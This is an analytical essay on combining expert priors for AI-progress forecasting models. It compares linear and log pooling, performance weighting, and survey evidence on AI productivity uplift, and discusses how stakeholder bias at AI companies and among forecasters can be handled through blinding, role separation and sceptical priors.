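A modeller can pool the experts' full distributions and then calculate the probability of an event, or calculate each expert's probability of the event and pool those. The two methods give the same answer with the linear pool but not with the log pool. For example, both experts give a probability of 11% that σ is between 0.8 and 1.25. Log pooling those two probabilities gives 11%, but log pooling the full distributions gives the same range a probability of 42%.

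The log pool has a different advantage, *external Bayesianity*, which means that the modeller gets the same result whether the experts update on new data before the pooling or the modeller updates the pool afterwards. Suppose someone measures σ as 2, with a log error of 0.8. If the modeller updates the linear pool, the second expert's share rises from 50% to 77%. If both experts update first and the modeller then pools them equally, that share is still 50%. The 77% seems more reasonable to me because the second expert predicted the measurement better, so the linear pool's lack of external Bayesianity is not obviously a fault.

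Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no rule can have both properties when a quantity has three or more possible values, unless it copies one expert. Genest and James Zidek reviewed this and related results two years later. A modeller therefore has to decide which property matters more for the forecast.

The linear pool also fails to preserve independence. Suppose two experts each consider σ and the slope of AI research taste independent, and both use a log standard deviation of 0.4 for each parameter, but the second expert's medians are four times as high. In the linear pool, the logarithms of the two parameters have a correlation of 0.75, because evidence that σ is high is also evidence that the second expert is right about other things. The simulation preserves this correlation only if it picks one expert for each whole run. If it picks an expert separately for each of ten parameters,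 only one run in 512 reflects a single expert's beliefs throughout.

### When the middle is a mistake

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), makes a good case for the log pool. Suppose there are three possibilities. One expert has all but ruled out the first, another has all but ruled out the second, and each splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. Together they have good evidence for the third possibility. The linear pool gives it just under 50%, while the log pool gives it about 95%. The thesis also cites work by Satopää and colleagues in which log pooling usually beat linear pooling on real forecasts.

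The σ experts could be in a similar position. If each has seen a few noisy experiments, and chance pushed one expert's results down and the other's up, the true σ may well be near 1. The log pool would then correctly give the most weight to a value that neither expert favoured.

Merging two experts' priors into a single compromise is wrong if the experts disagree about which model of research is correct, for example because each believes a different version of Whitfill and Wu's regression. The linear pool keeps the two possibilities separate.

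A facilitator can tell which situation applies by asking each expert what σ would be if the other's model were correct. If both experts then give about 0.5 for one model and about 2 for the other, they agree about σ within each model and disagree only about which model is right. The modeller can then pool their probabilities for the two models and keep a separate value of σ for each.

Checking how far the priors overlap before pooling them also helps. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for elicited priors, reports the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for distributions with no overlap and 1 for identical ones. For the σ experts it is 0.22, so their priors overlap little. With equal weights, this coefficient is also the total probability in the log pool before rescaling, so rescaling multiplies the pooled density by about 4.5.

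Log pooling is riskier still when the experts' priors have hard limits. As Williams and colleagues point out, if one expert gives a value zero probability, the pooled prior does too, however likely the other experts consider it. A log pool of the PERT curves from the cybersecurity study would therefore have covered only the range that all the experts allowed.

Good data would make the choice of pooling rule much less important. If someone measured σ as 1.5 with a log error of 0.1, the posterior median would be 1.52 with the linear pool and 1.47 with the log pool. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) plots pooled priors next to the resulting posteriors, which makes it easy to see whether the pooling rule still matters. It does for σ, because existing data barely distinguish the two experts and so leave the 11% and the 42% nearly unchanged.

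### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weights are the simplest choice. The main alternative is to use Cooke's scores on seed questions as weights, often with a cutoff that excludes poorly calibrated experts. These weights can be very uneven. In the earlier example with three experts, the highest-scoring expert would get about 96% of the weight, so the pooled prior would be little more than that expert's own.

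In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches using 33 professional studies. When they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, performance weighting did better in all but one study. That test favors performance weighting, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

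Performance weighting beat equal weighting because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, its distributions were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but their information scores were about twice as high, and the comparison multiplied the calibration and information scores. Robert Clemen had criticised the method in 2008 after finding the same pattern. Cooke objected that Clemen's test left out one question at a time, which raises the weight of an expert who answered a question badly just before the test on that question.

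Williams and colleagues cite several other comparisons in which equal weights did about as well as performance weights or only slightly worse. In their own study, experts estimated five quantities for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Equal weights, Cooke's weights and SHELF all did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but this was a single elicitation.

Equal weights seem safer for σ. Narrow ranges are useful if later data can show which are wrong, but hardly any data will show that a prior on σ is too narrow. Experts' answers to seed questions about AI benchmarks are also weak evidence of who understands σ.

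Chance also has a large effect on the scores when panels are small. Suppose two experts give equally wide ranges for ten quantities. Of the ten true values, 1, 4, 4 and 1 fall in the first expert's four intervals. The second expert's results are the same, except that one true value falls below the 5th percentile instead of near the median. The first expert would get 73% of the weight and the second 27%. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

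With equal weights, the pooled prior depends on which experts take part. If a third expert joins and agrees exactly with the second, the chance that σ exceeds 1 rises from 50% to 65% with the linear pool and to 72% with the log pool. That is reasonable if the third expert has independent evidence, but not if the two got their views from the same paper. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes a related problem in the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters. Forecasters skip rounds and return after long gaps, so the pooled forecast can change even when nobody has changed their mind.

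### How much AI experts disagree

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured disagreement among 339 experts using the linear pool. The pool's variance is the average variance of the experts' own distributions plus the variance of the experts' means. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, the average variance within experts' distributions made up 49% of the total, and the variance of their means made up 51%.

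The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small, so balancing the panel by profession would not remove the disagreement.

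The σ experts disagree more than this, since the gap between them accounts for 75% of the variance of ln σ in the linear pool. Log pooling removes the variance due to this gap when the experts' distributions are normal and equally wide. In that case, if the gap accounted for 51% of the variance, which is the panel's average, the log pool's standard deviation would be 70% of the linear pool's.

Murphy and colleagues warn that the linear pool may not give the most accurate forecast. If every expert is well calibrated, mixing their distributions generally produces ranges that are too wide. But experts are usually overconfident, so the extra width may partly correct their errors.

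The survey on the US economy found much less disagreement relative to uncertainty. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts both overall and on the assumption of rapid AI progress, which let them divide the variance in four. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
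|---|---|---|
| What happens to growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| How much AI progresses | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, and that disagreement about how capable AI will become contributes very little. This conclusion contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that the disagreement is about AI itself.

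The 0.3% depends on how much economists expected rapid AI progress to raise growth, as well as on how much they disagreed about its likelihood. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But their median growth forecast was 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.5% overall, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The same disagreement would matter far more among people who thought rapid progress would multiply growth several times over. The analysis also left out the 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, that implied an impossible distribution for slower progress.

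This kind of breakdown shows a modeller which parameters to ask about again, but not which experts are right. On AI capabilities, the minority has sometimes been much closer. The median panel member expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90%, which AI had passed by September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, although it solved only 5 of 15 problems.

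### Pooling the AI Impacts survey

The pooling rule also affects the results of the best-known survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts had always averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, which is a linear pool. Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results using the median probability for each year instead. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives lower chances of both very early and very late automation.

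The two curves differ because the answers are so polarised. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large group of researchers has probabilities near 0 and another has probabilities near 1. The mean falls between the two groups, while the median depends on which group is larger. The original mean curve for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority expects automation to take many centuries or never happen.

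Adamczewski also considered averaging log odds, which is how the log pool works for yes-or-no questions. This rule responds much more to extreme answers than the ordinary mean does. When one of two forecasts changes from 1% to 0.1% and the other stays at 10%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the log pool falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The rule failed on the survey data because many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, which pushed the pool to 0 or 1 too. Trimming the extremes fixes this, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst trims. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same result as averaging log odds after replacing every probability below 10% with 10% and every one above 90% with 90%.

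Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. The recommended curve, which also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski was much more confident about showing the range of opinion next to the curve. The middle half of the researchers gave automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%, a spread that the 20% figure alone doesn't show.

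### Running the model once per expert

A modeller can avoid pooling experts by running the model separately with each expert's priors and publishing all the results. The AI Futures Project does this with its own forecasters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each chose their own parameter values. Each person's forecasts are combined in a linear pool using their weights for the three anchors, but the project doesn't pool forecasts across the three people.

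Separate runs keep each person's beliefs about different parameters together, let readers trace a disagreement to its source, and show whether the disagreement is shrinking. After the August update, a reader pointed out that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates had not narrowed as those dates approached. Lifland replied that the ratio of the remaining times was a poor measure of the gap, but agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

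In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. These forecasters work together, use the same model and had all just revised their views after the same METR report, so their range doesn't represent the spread of expert opinion. In the economic survey, which ended in February 2026, economists gave an average probability of 14% to AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The questions and dates differ, but 35% is not the sceptical end of the debate.

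The main objection to separate runs is that officials need one distribution to make a decision. A government has to either adopt a safety rule or reject it, even if Kokotajlo's forecast supports the rule and Lifland's doesn't. If the modeller doesn't combine the forecasts, officials will, perhaps by picking the middle one or the one they like best.

If every forecast supports the same decision, the modeller doesn't need to choose weights. For example, a precaution that is worth its cost at a 35% chance is also worth it at 65%. If the forecasts support different decisions, the modeller can calculate the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose a rule costs 10 units and saves 40 if takeoff is fast, so it is worth adopting if that chance exceeds 25%. If the model gives 5% with one expert's prior and 60% with another's, the rule is worth adopting if the modeller gives the second expert more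 than about 36% of the weight.

This calculation is still a linear pool, but it combines the experts' forecasts rather than their separate parameters. It leaves the weights to the decision-maker, who only has to judge whether the second expert deserves more or less than 36%, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.

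## Experts with a stake in the answer

Many of the people who could estimate the parameters of an AI forecasting model stand to gain or lose from the forecast's result, or from how others use it. These *stakeholder experts* include staff at AI companies, campaigners, sceptics and the forecasters who build the models. Pooling rules nevertheless treat every expert's answer as an honest attempt at the truth.

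### What experts stand to gain or lose

The most obvious stake is money. When METR examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee who owns shares gains if investors believe that AI research is speeding up. Worries about employment are harder to interpret because they might lead someone either to play down what AI can do or to exaggerate it. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) quotes an employee with this worry, who felt they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job".

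People who have made public forecasts also have a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, looks better if AI progress is fast. Sceptics have the opposite stake. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time-horizon results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, and accuses METR of relying on a tiny, biased sample of its peers. Anyone who has published that argument would be embarrassed if AI took over AI research next year, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

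Policy aims can also bias forecasts toward faster or slower progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi wants AI companies to stop before AI can improve itself without human help, and a forecast of fast progress makes that case more urgent. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. A forecast of slow progress would make a slowdown seem less necessary.

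Finally, people become attached to their own models. Someone who has spent a year on a set of equations has reason to defend them and to prefer parameter values that make the output look sensible.

### Misreporting, motivated belief and selection

Some experts may give an answer they don't believe. Others come to believe what suits them, which psychologists call *motivated belief*. Even if every member is honest and careful, *selection* can bias a panel, because people with certain views were more likely to take the job.

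In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment that isolates motivated belief. They gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and rewarded them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Despite this reward, plaintiffs who knew their role before reading predicted about $18,600 more than defendants who did. When people learned their role only after reading, the gap was less than half as large, at about $6,900.

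Neither remedy corrects for selection. Someone who expects AI to transform the world is more likely to join a company that builds it than someone who thinks it is hype. The employees' average estimate of AI's impact would then be high even if nobody changed their mind after joining, and asking a hundred employees instead of ten would only measure that average more precisely.

### The people who know work for the companies

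A modeller could avoid most of these problems by asking only outsiders, but this would exclude the people who know most about how AI companies do research, because they work at those companies. The companies also hold the data that could narrow down the weakly identified parameters. According to the passages of METR's November 2026 assessment that thezvi quotes, Anthropic let METR see training compute in many areas, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff had contributed to its progress. A series of such figures from several companies might help a lot in estimating σ.

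The public can't use these figures because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Redacting them may well be the right decision for safety, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

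The estimated acceleration depends heavily on METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also has some stake in the answer. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR has some reason not to offend these companies because it needs their permission to evaluate their models again.

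### What people believe about AI's help, and what trials find

The best evidence on how well people judge AI's effect on their own work is a trial from early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the developer could use AI. Becker and colleagues then compared the time taken with what various people had expected:

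| | Change in time when AI was allowed | The same as a speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and they estimated their speed at about 1.5 times the measured value. A stake in the answer does not explain this error well. The economists were the furthest off, even though they were mostly academics and PhD students with little to gain from the success of a coding tool. Becker and colleagues had also given the outside experts an incentive to be accurate. A modeller who discounted only the answers of AI company staff would therefore miss an error that nearly everyone made.

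The tools in that trial are long out of date, so METR began another in August 2025 with more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection problem in the new trial. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

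The estimates were between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thinks they are probably too low. To see why, suppose that AI makes half of all developers 3 times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. The geometric mean speed-up is 1.9. If everyone in the faster half refuses to take part, the trial's estimate is 1.2. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

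METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

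This design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, so a modeller still needs an estimate of the older model's uplift. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2 on such work, Fable 5 gives 2.2, and the part above 1 grew almost sixfold. If Opus 4.6 gave 2, Fable 5 gives 3.6, and the part above 1 grew only 2.6-fold. The pilot also covers only one task, and its result is easy to measure.

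Surveys are much cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected the speed and the value of their work. These can differ. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week is working much faster, but if they would never have built it by hand, the value of their work may not have increased much. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. Forecasting models need estimates of AI's contribution to research, so value is the better quantity to ask about, but people find it harder to estimate.

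METR has several reasons to think the answers are too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 or more to questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply. Keen users did not take part in the follow-up to the 2025 trial, so the survey and the follow-up probably err in opposite directions.

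METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the error that the 2025 trial exposed, or they may have overcorrected because the trial was their organisation's best-known result, in which case employment and reputation would have pushed their answers down. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The AI Futures Project had even fewer data when it was building its early models. In late 2024 it asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up their whole company's progress on algorithms. Together with one answer that arrived later, the five estimates were 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The lowest came from someone who had left their company. The median is 1.2 and the mean is about 1.35, or 1.18 without the highest answer. At least two respondents seemed not to distinguish between speeding up researchers and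 speeding up progress.

### Anthropic's surveys and its safety threshold

Anthropic has surveyed its employees repeatedly and published some results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany its new models. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview used a Slack poll of 130 people, as METR points out. One of the earlier cards reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users, and the Mythos card reported an uplift of about 4.

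Forecasters don't quite agree on what that 4 measures. The AI Futures Project uses it as an average for coding uplift, while Kwa describes it as a median for employees' whole output. If Kwa is right, the figure for coding alone should be above 4, since AI probably helps less with the rest of the job.

By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

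Anthropic's own estimate for all its research is much lower. The Mythos card put the acceleration well short of a sustained doubling due to AI, which is one of the company's safety thresholds. Anthropic has reason to prefer a high number because fast progress impresses investors, but it also has reason to prefer a low one because crossing the threshold would oblige it to take the risks of automated research more seriously.

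A survey about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a low answer can come about without anyone lying. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises nearly every part of the design:

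- The title and the opening sentence told employees that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level.
- A heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so 16 people who all thought 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought 1%.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to those five, but not to the others, to clarify what they meant.

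After these exchanges, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the messages, and saw no reason in them to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it didn't change or remove anything.

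The next dispute was over how Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company called the effect large but still short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

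The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the company was to its threshold. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

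### Does a constant bias leave the trend intact?

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps. It uses their answers anyway, arguing that a constant bias shouldn't affect the rate of growth. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months.

Whether the argument works depends on the form of the bias. If every report is 1.2 times too high, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33. The part above 1 then grew 56-fold, from 0.04 to 2.33, doubling every 1.2 months. But if employees exaggerate only the part above 1 by a constant factor, the doubling time is unchanged. The table gives these cases and a few others, and its last column extends each trend from the second survey to an uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's threshold for replacing human coders.

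| Bias in the reports | True uplift at the start | True uplift at the end | Doubling time of the part above 1 | Time from the second survey to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 4 | 2.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Uplift is 1.2 times too high | 1.04 | 3.33 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| The part above 1 is twice too high | 1.13 | 2.5 | 2.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Time saved is 10 percentage points too high | 1.11 | 2.86 | 1.7 months | 5.8 months |
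| Uplift is right at the start and twice too high at the end | 1.25 | 2 | 3.5 months | 14.9 months |
| Uplift is 1.5 times too high | 0.83 | 2.67 | undefined | undefined |

Correcting for a constant exaggeration of 1.2 brings the date closer, because the lower starting point makes the growth look so much faster. A bias that grows has the opposite effect and almost triples the wait. (The project's own adjusted doubling time was three and a half months, and Kokotajlo's was five.)

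The 2025 trial gives a reason not to assume the convenient form. Developers reported a value 0.25 above 1 when the true value was 0.16 below 1, and multiplying a loss by a positive factor cannot produce a gain. The last row of the table applies roughly the exaggeration found in that trial, which puts the starting value below 1, so there is no gain to double.

The bias may also have grown, because the surveys covered different people at different times. As AI gets better at easy jobs, employees may do more low-value work and count it as a gain. METR's respondents, who rated both dates in a single survey, put the value of AI's help at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. The part above 1 therefore doubled about every seven months, though this estimate relies on people's memory of how useful AI was a year earlier.

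The October polls allow a rough check. If the part of the uplift above 1 had kept doubling every two months after April, employees would have reported an uplift of about 26 by October. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time it would have been about 8, and with three and a half months about 11. The reported 12 is close to the last of these, but this only shows that the adjusted trend predicts what employees say.

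The reported gains can be checked against the pace of research. Under Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power 0.55, research would be 3.9 times as fast if every researcher had the 12-fold gain that employees reported in October. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made research 1.7 times as fast, which requires a gain of only 2.6-fold per researcher. For May 2026 they used an acceleration of 1.2, which implies a 1.4-fold gain, when employees had recently reported a 4-fold gain. By this calculation, employees exaggerated the increase in their productivity (the multiplier minus 1) about 7.6-fold in spring and 6.8-fold in autumn. These ratios are similar, which supports the project's argument, but both accelerations are partly guesses and the October figure covers only people with the newest model.

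Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power is 1. If σ is 0.4 and the weights are the same, a genuine 12-fold gain also makes research 1.7 times as fast, because computing power holds it back. The October figures are therefore equally consistent with honest reports and a severe shortage of computing power, or exaggerated reports and a mild shortage. The spring figures suggest some exaggeration, since a genuine 4-fold gain with σ at 0.4 would have made research 1.5 times as fast rather than 1.2, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. If the size of the experts' bias is unknown, it is another weakly identified parameter.

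### When modellers are their own experts

The people who built the AI Futures Model set most of its parameters. They know which way each parameter moves the forecast, they have published earlier forecasts, and readers will judge them by the result. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August 2026 that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, and disclosed one exception. Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting the parameters for uplift.

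This is better practice than most forecasters follow, but not looking protects only partly when the model is so simple. In the three-parameter version, Kokotajlo's values of 2, five months and 20 put the end of human coding 21 months away. Values of 3, four months and 15 would put it 11 months away, and values of 1.5, six months and 32 would put it 36 months away. Each of these changes would be easy to defend, so small biases in the same direction can change the forecast a lot without anyone noticing.

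Modellers can also introduce bias when they correct other people's answers. The late 2024 survey had a median of 1.2, but the *AI 2027* website gave 1.05 for December 2024. Lifland gave sensible reasons for the difference. The survey and the website compared today's AI with AI from different years, researchers tend to forget that progress speeds up by a smaller factor than labour itself, and the modellers gave some weight to their own views.

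Lifland couldn't say exactly how they got from one number to the other. The correction cuts the part above 1 to a quarter of its size, a difference of two doublings, or ten months at Kokotajlo's rate. A reader asked whether the project could word the question so that the answers needed no correction, or announce the correction before seeing the answers. Both seem worth doing, and announcing the correction in advance takes almost no effort.

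### Separating advocates from evaluators

Nuclear safety experts faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Two large studies estimated the earthquake risk at power plants in the central and eastern United States, one for the government regulator and one by the power industry's research institute. The regulator's study gave much higher average risks at many sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, under Robert Budnitz, examined why, and reported in 1997 that the main cause was the way the studies had questioned experts and combined their answers. Its procedure assigns people to separate roles:

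| Role | Task | Who might do it for σ |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | Argues for a particular theory | A researcher who believes that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck |
| Resource expert | Supplies data and explains its faults, without arguing for a theory | Company staff who know how their employer allocates computing power |
| Evaluator | Questions the proponents and weighs all the theories | Economists and AI researchers who haven't published an estimate |
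| Integrator | Builds a distribution that covers the range of defensible views | A statistician |
| Peer reviewer | Watches the whole process and can object at any stage | People from outside the project |

Proponents argue with one another in a workshop, and evaluators must explain in writing the weight they gave each theory. One person may hold both roles but must say which one they are speaking in. This deals with stakes quite well, because nobody asks a proponent to be neutral. An Anthropic researcher could make the best case for a high σ and leave someone else to decide how much weight to give it.

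The procedure is slow, however. Larger SSHAC studies have taken years, while the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In a small field, it is also hard to find evaluators who know enough and have no published position. Reviewers also need to see the evidence, which they can't do when a company redacts most of it.

Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held on AI risk models came to similar conclusions. They thought that no organisation should both work for a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model and outsiders to challenge it with independent information. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators to companies at random, so that a company can't choose a friendly one. It further suggests giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets, which could reduce the conflict between secrecy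 and review.

Jackson and colleagues are more cautious about a consensus body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments that benefit from low estimates have put pressure on that panel, and AI companies would have similar reasons to press for low estimates of risk.

### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Doctors who run a clinical trial usually hope the new treatment works and tend to expect too much of it. In 2011 Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues compared what investigators had expected with what they found in 359 cancer trials funded by the US government. The investigators typically overestimated the effect 1.34-fold in trials that gave a clear answer and 1.86-fold in those that didn't. The effect matched their expectations in only 17% of trials.

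Statisticians responded by analysing trials with more than one prior. David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar described a standard pair in 1994. The *sceptical prior* is centred on no effect and gives a 5% chance to an effect at least as large as the investigators hope for. The *enthusiastic prior* is centred on that hoped-for effect and gives a 5% chance to no effect or harm. A result good enough to convince someone with the sceptical prior should convince nearly everyone.

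One could do the same for coding uplift, with the employees' figure of 4 as the hoped-for effect. Both priors would be lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.84, but the sceptical one would have a median of 1 and the enthusiastic one a median of 4. Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 2 with a log error of 0.3. The sceptic's median becomes 1.9 and the enthusiast's 2.2, so the choice of prior hardly matters. If the log error is 1.5, the medians are 1.2 and 3.4, so the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

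When a parameter is weakly identified, the data usually can't reconcile the results from a sceptical prior with those from the stakeholders' optimistic one. Running the model with both priors shows how much of the forecast depends on the stakeholders' optimism, but it can't show which prior is better. Some parameters also have no obvious sceptical value. "No effect" is a clear sceptical value for a drug or a coding tool, but a σ of 1 is not more neutral than a σ of 0.5.

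### Bias parameters, balanced panels, disclosure and blinding

A modeller can also include the bias in the model. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the reported uplift equals the logarithm of the true uplift plus a bias b, which has its own prior. Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed 1.5-fold, which suggests a value of about 0.4 for b. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for b, a reported uplift of 4 gives an estimated true uplift of 2.7, with a 90% range from 1.6 to 4.4.

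This at least makes the correction visible, so readers can change it. But the reports depend only on the sum of the two unknowns, so more surveys will never separate them. Only an experiment that measures the same people's actual uplift can do that, and few people have run one. The prior for b above is based on data from 16 developers using early-2025 AI tools.

Balancing the panel by profession would change little, judging by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. An organiser might instead invite equal numbers of optimists and sceptics, but their biases would cancel only if they were equally large, and the organiser's idea of a middle view would largely determine the result.

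Readers can adjust for a stake that an expert discloses, but they may not adjust enough. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure is still worthwhile because a modeller can't set up the sceptical case without it, but it shouldn't replace the other remedies.

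*Blinding* hides information that would let an expert's stake influence their answer. In a survey, this can simply mean using a neutral title and an answer scale from 0% to 100%, as METR recommended to Anthropic. Particle physicists often have a computer add a secret number to their result until they have fixed every choice in the analysis, and forecasters could similarly add a hidden number of months to every date. Blinding doesn't affect selection, and it is weakest for people who know the model well, because they know that a higher uplift brings the dates forward even when they can't see the true dates.

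### Why stakeholders should stay on the panel

Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who have watched AI change research from the inside. It wouldn't leave a neutral panel either, because outside forecasters also have reputations and policy views. In Todd's scoring, company leaders forecast more accurately than superforecasters, who mostly have no stake in AI companies. But company leaders may be less reliable about a parameter that nobody will ever check than about a benchmark score that will be published within a year.

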